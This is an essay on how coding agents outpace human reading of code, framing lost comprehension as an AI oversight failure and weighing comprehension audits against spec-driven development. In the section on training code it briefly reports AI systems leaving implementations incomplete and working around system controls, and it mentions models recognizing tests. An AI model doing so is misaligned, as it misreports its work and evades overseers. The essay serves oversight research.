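# Human Loss of Understanding of Agent-Built Software as an Oversight Failure

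## What it means to understand a program, and why oversight depends on it

Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a software task is done. They can write code much faster than anyone can read it, and some of that code goes into use before any person can explain how it works. In AI safety, this is an oversight problem because the people who approve an agent's work should notice when it is wrong, and they can only do that if they know enough about the program.

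### The theory of a program

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a team in an entrepreneurship course she taught, where students built software products over a semester and worked fast to ship features. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey investigated with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and the team hadn't written the reasons down.

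This is a teacher's diagnosis of one team, with no comparison group, and Storey does not report how much of the code AI wrote. Student projects also got stuck before AI. In Storey's diagnosis, the students lacked what the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the term "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

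Someone who has the theory of a program has three abilities. They can say which part of the real world each piece of the code deals with, and where the code handles any relevant part of that world. They can explain why each piece is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and therefore where the change belongs. Storey's students lacked the last two abilities.

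Naur's best evidence is the case of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the full annotated text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities that made the patches unnecessary. The first group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made that structure useless.

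Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some fit the theory of the program and others don't, and only a person who has the theory can tell which. This matters for oversight because a bad patch can work, and tests of the program's behavior would not catch it.

Naur also wrote that a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

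Naur went further and held that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". That seems too strong for the evidence, which consists of the compiler and one industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Those cases show that good documentation was not enough for motivated professionals, but not that rebuilding a theory from it is impossible. Some recent work on agents rejects the claim. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside minds, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written natural language can convey a theory very effectively. Both papers could be right about what an agent can recover from a set of files, but Storey's students would still have been stuck, because the people responsible for the product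 could not answer questions about it.

None of this requires one person to understand everything. Storey says explicitly that software development never worked that way, and that a team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely.

### Comprehension debt

The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between the amount of code in a system and the amount that any human really understands. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) cites an earlier blog post, from September 2025, with the phrase in its title. Storey defines a related term, cognitive debt, as the gap that builds up between a system as it keeps changing and what its team collectively knows about how it works, why it works that way and how it can be changed.

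Osmani's version counts code, which makes it easy to picture but a little misleading, because ten thousand lines that nobody has read may do no harm if nobody ever needs to change them. Ahmad's definition, which *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) takes up, compares what a team understands with what it needs to understand to maintain and modify its code. By that definition, a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt, while a team that delegates heavily to AI can keep its debt low by checking and explaining what the AI produces.

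Comprehension debt is a gap in people's understanding of the code, which distinguishes it from technical debt, the shortcuts and messy structure that make code harder to change later. A competent stranger could find technical debt by reading the code. Storey notes that AI tools may reduce technical debt by cleaning up a codebase while the team's understanding of it gets worse.

Agent-written code that nobody understands can also be confused with old code that a team has inherited. Steve Krouse (2025), writing about "vibe coding", in which people prompt an AI for software and forget that the code exists, says programmers already call code that nobody understands "legacy code". The practical symptoms are similar, but somebody once understood most legacy code. Storey argues that a developer who writes even messy code by hand builds at least a partial mental model of it, whereas a developer who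 accepts generated code may not. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) similarly observes that developers can now have to work out how code functions when they have only just produced it themselves. In Naur's terms, an inherited program has died, but agent-written code that nobody has studied was never alive, so no original author can give the kind of personal advice that rescued Naur's second group.

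This gap in understanding is not entirely new, since developers have long pasted in solutions they did not follow and built on libraries they had never read. Storey claims that the gap can now grow faster and is hard to notice. Some teams notice it and go ahead anyway. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based partly on interviews, one participant described this policy: "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward."

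### How a change gets into a codebase

A coding agent consists of a large language model, which is a neural network that generates text, and a program that gives the model tools. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) calls this program the harness, and the record of everything that happens during a run the trace. The agent works in a loop. In the version that OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes, the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model may respond by calling a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the call and sends the result back to the model for the next round. The loop may take many rounds, and it ends when the model sends the user a message saying that the work is complete.

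In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, someone asks for a "like" button on a page, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and returns the result for a person to check. OpenAI notes that the primary output in such cases is often the edited code, and that the closing message only signals the end of the turn. A busy developer can read that message without reading the code.

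In most organizations the edit then becomes a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for approval (Meta calls it a diff). Automated tests run on it. In code review, a person other than the author reads the changed lines, asks questions, perhaps requests corrections, and approves the change. The team then merges it into the shared codebase, and it becomes part of the next release.

Review takes more than reading the changed lines. In the discussion under Shlegeris (2024), *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, one participant describes reviewing an AI's pull request. The reviewer has to rate its quality and determine whether it does active harm, such as opening a security hole. That requires understanding the relevant parts of the codebase, the tests the AI added, and the purpose of the change, and the reviewer may also want to read the agent's trace.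 This understanding is a good part of Naur's program theory, and the reviewer needs it before opening the pull request.

Review also used to produce some of the understanding it relied on. To review a colleague's pull request, an engineer had to work out what the code did, which brought out hidden assumptions and left at least two people who knew about the change. Osmani attributes this to relative speed. When code was slower to produce, a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior engineer could write it, so reading everything was feasible. Now a junior engineer with an agent can generate code faster than a senior engineer can critically examine it. Osmani argues this from experience and offers no measurements, and plenty of reviewers skimmed even before agents. Still, the logic seems right for medium-sized and large teams. Engineers used to gain understanding from both writing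 and reviewing code. Agents now do much of the writing, so review has to supply nearly all of the understanding just when there is the most code to review.

### Too difficult to judge, or too much to read

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "scalable oversight" for the general problem of getting safe behavior from an AI system when the evaluation that matters is impractical to perform often. For an office-cleaning robot, the best measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. Trainers therefore use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but these don't exactly track what people care about. A robot could leave no visible dirt by covering the mess. The paper is about training, but checking whether tests pass is an obvious counterpart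 in software to checking for visible dirt.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight differently, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to a task. Under this definition, the supervisor may lack the expertise to tell whether an answer is right, even with a week to check it.

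So the term covers output that is too difficult to judge and output that is too plentiful to read. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both as sources of the problem, and Shlegeris argues that people think too much about difficulty. In the case Shlegeris considers more central, a human could eventually understand any particular action of the AI, but the time this takes is prohibitive across all of them. What matters then is the budget for checking each action. (For a sufficiently subtle action the distinction disappears, since checking it would use up the whole project's budget.)

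An agent needs much less skill to write code faster than people can read it than to write code that even the best available expert can't judge, because every line can be ordinary. The leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume may overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. I expect exceptions, such as a routine that rests on unfamiliar mathematics, but most software is not like that.

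A large volume of changes can also make each change harder to review. Shlegeris describes a person who could check any one action given enough time. In a codebase, the time needed grows as changes go in unread, because judging a change depends on knowing the code around it, and each unread change leaves the reviewer knowing a smaller share of that code. The developer Simon Willison (2026) describes this happening on solo projects after prompting entire features into existence without reviewing how they worked. This went surprisingly well, but Willison lost any firm mental model of what the projects could do. Each additional feature became harder to reason about, until Willison could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

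There is some early evidence that AI can help people who are short of time to read. In one of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could question a chatbot that made frequent mistakes. Across this task and a set of specialist exam questions, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study had eight participants, and its questions were multiple-choice with known answers, unlike the questions a reviewer faces in a pull request.

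### Capacity, demand and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that "Can people keep up?" combines. It counts someone as having oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, labor and tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight people actually achieve, not demand minus capacity, because an organization may be able to check its work and decide not to.

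Chan and colleagues wrote these definitions for AI research and development, but they also apply to an ordinary codebase. In a hypothetical example, two developers maintain a booking system for a chain of clinics, and every pull request needs a proper human review. All quantities in the example are in pull requests per week.

| Situation | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
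| Before agents | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| With agents, developers still know the code | 40 | 30 | 12 | 28 |
| With agents, developers have lost track of the code | 40 | 15 | 6 | 34 |

Before agents, the developers have 15 hours a week for review. They get 10 pull requests a week and each takes an hour to review, so they read everything. Agents raise the number to 40 and do most of the typing, which leaves the developers 30 hours a week for review. But the clinics want new features, and the developers spend only 12 hours reviewing. They merge the other 28 pull requests without a proper review, although they had time to review 18 of them.

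Some months later, neither developer can say how the cancellation rules work, and a proper review takes two hours because they must first relearn the surrounding code. They still have 30 hours and still spend 12 of them on review, and neither staffing nor the agents' output has changed. But their capacity has halved and the gap has grown to 34. A manager who tracked only the hours spent on review would not notice the problem.

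The gap could also narrow. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the demand for oversight, and that agents' extensive logs and automated checking tools could raise the capacity for it. If half of the 40 pull requests were so routine that they needed no human reader, and the developers spent their 12 hours on the other half, the gap in the second row would fall from 28 to 8.

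There are four main positions on what to do. The first is to keep people's own understanding intact, and Bodkin and colleagues would go as far as halting work on a component until the people responsible can explain it. The second is to move that understanding up to specifications (statements of what the software must do) and machine-checked proofs. Haldar takes a similar view in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, and thinks that for some kinds of app the code is already just something to regenerate from the specification. The third is to hand review to other agents, which can read about as fast as agents write. The fourth is to require the agents that write the code to keep it, and the record of how they made it, clear enough for a responsible person to follow in the time available.

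## The case that people must keep understanding the software they answer for

The argument for keeping people's understanding intact starts from the point that a reviewer's approval is evidence that a change is sound only if the reviewer can tell sound changes from faulty ones. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's changes has a fault that the automated tests miss. A reviewer who can't tell which changes are faulty approves both kinds at the same rate, so one in ten of the approved changes is still faulty. A reviewer who understood enough to reject half of the faulty changes while approving all the sound ones would cut that share to about one in twenty. Bodkin and colleagues write that approving AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless", and in this example they are right, because the first reviewer's approval makes a change no less likely to be faulty.

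Checking work doesn't always take the competence needed to produce it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, points out that some checks are bounded, and that overseeing work with a bounded check takes less work than producing it. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, even if they could never have solved the equation themselves. For ill-structured or unfamiliar problems, checking takes the same competence as doing the work. In software, a few lines of code can confirm that a program sorts a list correctly. No comparable test can settle whether a cancellation rule is the one a clinic needs, or whether a filter removes the right documents from a model's training data. An approval therefore adds what the approver can tell beyond the checks that have already run, which is often nothing if the approver doesn't understand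 the change.

Where no bounded check exists, an approver has a lot to keep in mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve an agent's steps effectively, a person has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, and follow the agent's plan over many steps while remembering what the agent has already done. They argue that current interfaces do not support this work.

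People also remain responsible for software after they approve it. When it fails in use, somebody has to work out, usually in a hurry, which assumption was wrong. An agent can help, but if its diagnosis is wrong, people who never understood the code have nothing to compare it with.

### Code that trains the next model

The argument is strongest in AI laboratories, where agents write part of the code that trains their successors. A fault in training code may change a model's behavior only slightly, which makes it harder to notice than a fault in a clinic's booking system that sends two patients to the same appointment. Bodkin and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to detect such a training fault, and fixing one can mean retraining the model. These faults may not be accidental, since AI systems have left implementations incomplete and worked around system controls. Rules that take effect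 when a company releases a model come too late to address this risk, because laboratories use new models internally first.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, thinks it could come soon. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and gives a personal range of several months to several years.

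METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found some evidence that AI development at Anthropic is accelerating. It examined about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself accounted for much of the difference. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

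A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety says that people must explicitly approve, and help with, any copying or improvement that an AI system makes of itself. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a laboratory can't meaningfully comply if the people giving approval don't understand what they are approving.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite a filmed interview in which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave a figure of 80%, and the Cloud Next 2026 keynote, in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and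 engineers approved it. None of the three figures measures how well anyone understood the code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Quantity is a much better measure of the oversight needed, because somebody has to read the lines. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. If reading the fixes took only a tenth as long as writing them, reviewing them properly would still have taken one person nearly five months. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it,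 and The Decoder reports that this has already happened at Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on research as well as code in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Campbell (2026) covered the figures for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Leads" means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.

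Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition does not require the human to understand anything. A person can correct an agent's course with little understanding of the software, by noticing that a result looks wrong and asking again. For the same reason, they do not accept the rate at which staff intervene as a measure of comprehension, although they consider it the closest thing the laboratories publish.

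Some staff at AI companies openly say how little code they now read. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and was an early developer of the Lean theorem prover, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote this passage, and also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon and sees no real choice but to have one instance of the company's Astra model read another's output. Roon thinks this is recent: "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An employee whom Anthropic quotes anonymously described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

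These three people are not a random sample. Selsam's statement is mainly about a different danger, that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, and the Anthropic employee was describing bad days. Still, their accounts show that experienced staff at two leading laboratories have noticed the problem in their own work. No laboratory has published a measurement of how well its staff understand their software, so we can't tell how typical these three are.

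Developers still expect to answer for the code. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analyzed 2025 writings by four prominent early adopters and then surveyed practitioners in 2026. Accountability rested firmly with humans in the 2025 writings, and the survey found that this was fundamentally still true, even though agents had become much more involved. The study is exploratory and does not support statistical generalization. If the pattern is common, people remain responsible for the code while agents do the work that used to give people their understanding of it.

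### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody proposes that people understand every line, so the position needs some account of how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, offer one. They start from a person's capacity to maintain and update a mental model of the task, covering its logic, how the system behaves and the limits within which it works. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum level of this capacity at which the person can still do three things:

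- find errors in an output that looks plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognize when the work has gone outside its limits, and escalate.

A developer needs all of these abilities to meet the threshold, so one who is good at spotting bugs but can't reconstruct why a component exists falls below it.

Reconstruction is close to Naur's requirement that a programmer be able to explain why each part of a program is the way it is. Recognizing limits goes beyond that requirement, because Naur's programmers extended their own work and did not have to decide when to stop a machine that was doing so for them.

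Lin and colleagues define the threshold relative to a domain, a role and a way of using the AI rather than as a number, which seems unavoidable. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly holds that whether someone's understanding is adequate depends on the person, what they need to understand and the purpose. An engineer approving a new button needs to know much less than one approving a change to a training run.

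Below the threshold, Lin and colleagues say, oversight becomes "empty". The person still clicks "approve" and the organization still records a human in the loop, but that person could not govern the system if something went wrong. This is true by definition, since the threshold is the point at which the three capacities fail. The substantive claims are that heavy delegation pushes people toward the threshold, which experiments on comprehension can test, and that oversight collapses abruptly there instead of declining gradually.

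Lin and colleagues expect an abrupt collapse because, they argue, AI assistance makes up for missing knowledge as long as everything is normal. Tests pass and changes ship, so nobody notices the loss until an anomaly requires someone to reconstruct what the system did. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people would get less practice at diagnosing failures. The mechanism is plausible, but they report no experiment that locates a sharp drop. The loss could equally be gradual but discovered suddenly. Either way, an organization would need to test people's understanding before an emergency.

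They therefore propose checks that people take without AI assistance. For software engineers, these include walking through the code's invariants (conditions that must always hold), diagnosing a bug that an examiner has planted, explaining the rationale for an extension before writing it, and tracing the causes of a past incident. Engineers need to know what the code assumes, how it can fail and why it is structured as it is, but they don't need to remember syntax or be able to write the whole system by hand. The characteristic sign of failure is debugging by handing the problem back to the AI.

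If people can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend that the organization redesign how they work with the AI, narrow their duties (for instance by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. They especially object to leaving the blame with a person who has no real control.

### The individual developer's rule

A single developer can apply the same idea without an institution. *Think Tax*, a blog post about the cost of AI-generated code, proposes an "explain test", under which developers don't merge a function unless they can explain what it does and why. The post adds that "Claude wrote it" is no defense, because engineers are professionally responsible for every line they approve. It also recommends that developers write their own comments, and that they refactor as soon as the code works because the motivation to understand it disappears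 afterward.

The rule is easy to adopt and would have helped Storey's students. The post's timetable, in which review slackens after 30 days and comprehension collapses after 180, has no data behind it. The rule's weakness is that developers judge their own understanding. *Ascertaining Learning* observes that people judge their own comprehension badly and that the least competent judge it worst. Reading a fluent explanation from an agent probably makes this worse, since following an explanation feels a lot like being able to produce one. A developer with a deadline also has a strong incentive to be lenient.

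### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development must explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops.

The unit of an audit is a contribution, defined as a meaningful piece of work that changes the organization's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. It could be a new training recipe, the integration of a dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution can be any size, and one may contain hundreds of commits (individually saved edits) spread over many pull requests, or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did. This unit is sensible because a team might be able to explain every pull request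 separately and still not know how the parts work together.

Contributors need a deep understanding of the architecture, how the implementation behaves and the process that led to it. They need good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They need only a limited understanding of the trained model's internals and the root causes of its behavior, and nobody has to know more than the industry does. The standard applies to the group, so each question needs only one person who can answer it.

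The whole process has six stages:

1. Auditors with the expertise of specialists in the field join the laboratory for an extended period and get the kind of introduction a new technical employee would get.
2. They monitor the work, including code changes, experiments, upcoming releases and indirect signs of declining attention.
3. They select contributions to audit within a fixed budget, some at random and others for their importance or because of warning signs.
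4. They prepare, examine the contributors and write a graded report.
5. The organization appeals or responds to the findings, and the auditors verify any remedy.
6. An audit review board looks at trends across audits, and the auditors adjust their standards in light of experience.

The examination resembles a thesis defense. Auditors prepare without telling the contributors and notify them only when scheduling the meeting, too late for them to fix a serious gap in their understanding. For perhaps ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why it is designed the way it is, what it depends on and how it fails. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or generate answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved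 it.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which they generated with an AI model and edited. A five-person team has built a system that runs many training experiments, gives each a combined score and automatically promotes the best model to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The tests pass and a person has reviewed every pull request. The team lead describes the architecture well and defends the combined score. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the system excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a contributor opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing measurements with the median of the completed runs. The system could therefore promote a model from a run that never finished, and nobody in the room knows whether it has.

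The team fails. A pass requires an adequate answer from somebody on every aspect in the deep tier, and due consideration of the findings and analysis. A team with gaps only in noncritical areas gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area results in failure.

After a failure, the contributors pause development of the contribution, and the organization pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal testing. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal and end when the auditors verify that the team understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, or the failure affects a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases.

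A team can pass an audit even if its work is wrong. In a second fictional case, an engineer finds an odd result in an evaluation, repeats the run, gets a normal result and ships the report. The engineer has a poor reason for setting the first run aside and, when questioned, admits being unable to justify it. The team still passes, with recommendations, because it knows what it did and can reason about the weakness. Bodkin and colleagues chose this standard so that a failure means only that understanding has been lost, and so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. Under this standard, a laboratory could pass every audit and still train a model on bad evidence.

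### How many audits it takes to find a problem

Auditors can examine only a few contributions, so it matters how quickly a random sample would reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

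1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To reach a detection probability *d*, the auditors need the smallest whole number *n* that is at least ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.99, the formula gives 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, at 98.998%, so the auditors need 17. With *p* = 0.05 it gives 89.8, so they need 90. The same calculation produces the rest of the table in Bodkin and colleagues:

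| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number, but it would almost certainly expose a laboratory where 25% of the work would fail. Smaller problems are much easier to miss. At a failure rate of 5%, a laboratory has a 42% chance of passing all 17 audits.

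In the formula, *p* is the rate at which contributions fail audits, which may be lower than the rate at which people fail to understand them. If 25% of contributions are poorly understood but auditors recognize only 60% of those cases, *p* is 0.15, and a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure takes 29 audits. The assumption that audit results are independent is also doubtful if the same few teams produce most of the failures, in which case spreading the audits across teams would help.

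Random sampling is a poor way to find one dangerous component. If a laboratory completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands one of them, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to detect a systematic loss of understanding, and they propose that auditors use warning signs to choose part of the sample. One sign they suggest is fewer review comments per line, which they found in open-source AI projects.

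### Objections to the audits

The limited tier addresses concerns about feasibility because it does not ask contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, which nobody can fully do for a large neural network. The other two tiers cover code, design and experiments, which engineers were already expected to understand when people did the work themselves. Regulators already test people as well as products in some fields. For example, they certify the knowledge of nuclear plant operators, although Bodkin and colleagues concede that the principles behind a reactor are much better understood than those behind an AI model.

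Time is a harder problem than neural networks. If engineers merge eight times as much code, the group has to learn far more to meet the same standard, and an audit doesn't give them more time to do it. They would have to slow down or build things that are easier to understand. Bodkin and colleagues call the audits a "safety brake" and want them to counterbalance productivity targets, so they presumably accept this, but a laboratory that adopts agents for speed might not.

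Contributors could also cram for an audit. The defenses are short notice, unannounced preparation, follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, and permission for auditors to fail anyone they suspect of cheating. These should catch most rehearsed answers, because in the fictional case the gap appeared only when the auditor followed up. Someone who crammed successfully would at least understand that contribution, but the sample would then be misleading about the contributions nobody had crammed for.

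Audits might produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that technical staff are supposed to understand and control what they build, that the group shares responsibility, and that the rules forbid disciplinary action or retaliation. That design is reasonable, but it will come under pressure because a failing grade can stop a release that a whole company is waiting for. Colleagues will know who took part, and may think less of them even if the failure stays out of their performance reviews.

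Competitive pressure is the most serious objection. A laboratory that pauses falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to weaken its audits, and an auditor who depends on the laboratory for money or access has a reason to accept this. Bodkin and colleagues propose an independent review board, public reports and rules against conflicts of interest, and they say the strongest remedy would be an external mandate on all competitors. They are encouraged that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. The redactions in METR's assessment show how much control a laboratory can keep over what outsiders learn, even after inviting evaluators in.

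The direct labor cost is small by comparison. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting the work of giving auditors access. At that rate of roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, 17 audits would need about 770 hours and 90 would need about 4,100, which is eight people working full time for a quarter. Few people are qualified, so finding eight might be harder than paying them. The estimate leaves out the cost of halted releases and of the time engineers would spend learning what their agents built, and both could be much larger.

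Nobody has piloted comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rubrics immature. In the pilot they propose, two auditors would grade each team separately before conferring, and success would require them to agree at least 90% of the time. That would show whether the grades are consistent, but if nearly every team passed, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. The findings also would not oblige the laboratory to stop anything, so the most contentious part of the proposal would remain untested.

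## The case for understanding specifications and proofs instead of code

Comprehension audits would leave engineers short of time. Advocates of the second position would address this by reducing how much engineers have to understand. People would write and control a specification, and leave the code to agents and automated checks.

Supporters usually argue from the history of compilers. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Now they write source code, which a compiler translates, and hardly anyone reads the output because compilers are reliable. Haldar adds that nobody audits the decisions of a garbage collector, the component that frees memory a program no longer needs. If agents became as reliable, people could stop reading source code too.

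### Why forgetting the code might be acceptable

Haldar dislikes the term "cognitive debt" because it implies that all debt is a mistake. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and a startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to ship messy code now and fix it later. In finance, borrowing in this way is called leverage, and it increases losses as well as gains. Haldar thinks teams should treat lost understanding the same way, and ask how much risk they are taking and what they gain from it.

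This works well for a prototype, since a team that throws the code away never has to understand it. It's less convincing for software that a clinic will run for ten years. Unlike a borrower, who knows the principal and the interest rate, a team that has lost track of its code may not find out how much it no longer understands until it needs to change something, as happened to Storey's students.

Haldar's better argument is that developers already rely on abstraction. Nobody writing an app keeps the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind too. A theory of a program has to fit in a human brain, so developers have to treat most of the system as parts with known behavior. Naur's requirement then applies to whichever layer people make decisions about, and that layer could move up from code to specifications.

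Haldar also thinks that supervising nearly reliable agents is a bad job for people, and cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants, *The Ironies of Automation*. Automation in those plants took over the routine work and left operators to handle rare emergencies with little practice. A developer watching an agent write code is in a similar position.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives a more practical reason for the growing interest in machine-checked proof. Developers don't fully understand the programs that agents write, so they need some other assurance that the programs are correct, and agents also make that assurance easier to produce.

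### What people would check instead

The simplest version of this approach is a personal rule that Martin (2026) describes following in *Human PR Review Is Next*: "I will not read a line of this code". Martin writes the user stories (short statements of what a user needs) and tries out the finished software as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, Martin would check whether the scores match the games, whether any passwords leak into the logs, and whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds. Agents write automated tests for these concerns, and Martin doesn't read the tests line by line either.

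Martin admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but accepts the risk in order to work faster. If the tests pass, Martin knows of nothing to fix, though the code may still have faults. Martin also concedes that review taught people the codebase and that teams now need another way to learn it. The trade-off looks reasonable for a hobby project or a sports service, but much worse when a fault could harm people who never agreed to it.

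*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) turns the idea into a process for organizations called spec-driven agentic development. People state their intent and develop it into a machine-readable specification. Agents write the code, separate agents verify it, and a person signs off on the release. This partly revives the "waterfall" method, in which teams settled requirements and design in documents before writing any code. Agile methods displaced waterfall partly because a long specification was often out of date by the time the software existed.

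Nguyen and Nguyen argue that agents change this calculation. Agile teams kept much of their specification in conversations and in their heads, which worked while the same people wrote the code, but an agent has no access to those conversations. Because agents make code easy to produce, a team can also revise its specification in small batches instead of freezing it for years. They cite earlier evidence that the quality of agents' output falls sharply without a rigorous specification.

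Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, is more specific about what the documents should contain. Much of what makes a change correct is in neither the code nor the tests. Examples are the reason for a retry limit, the unit in which another team stores a value, and an approach the project tried and rejected. Gholinejad calls this knowledge "decisions and contracts" and proposes that people check it instead of each change. Automated gates would then compare every change with the approved record.

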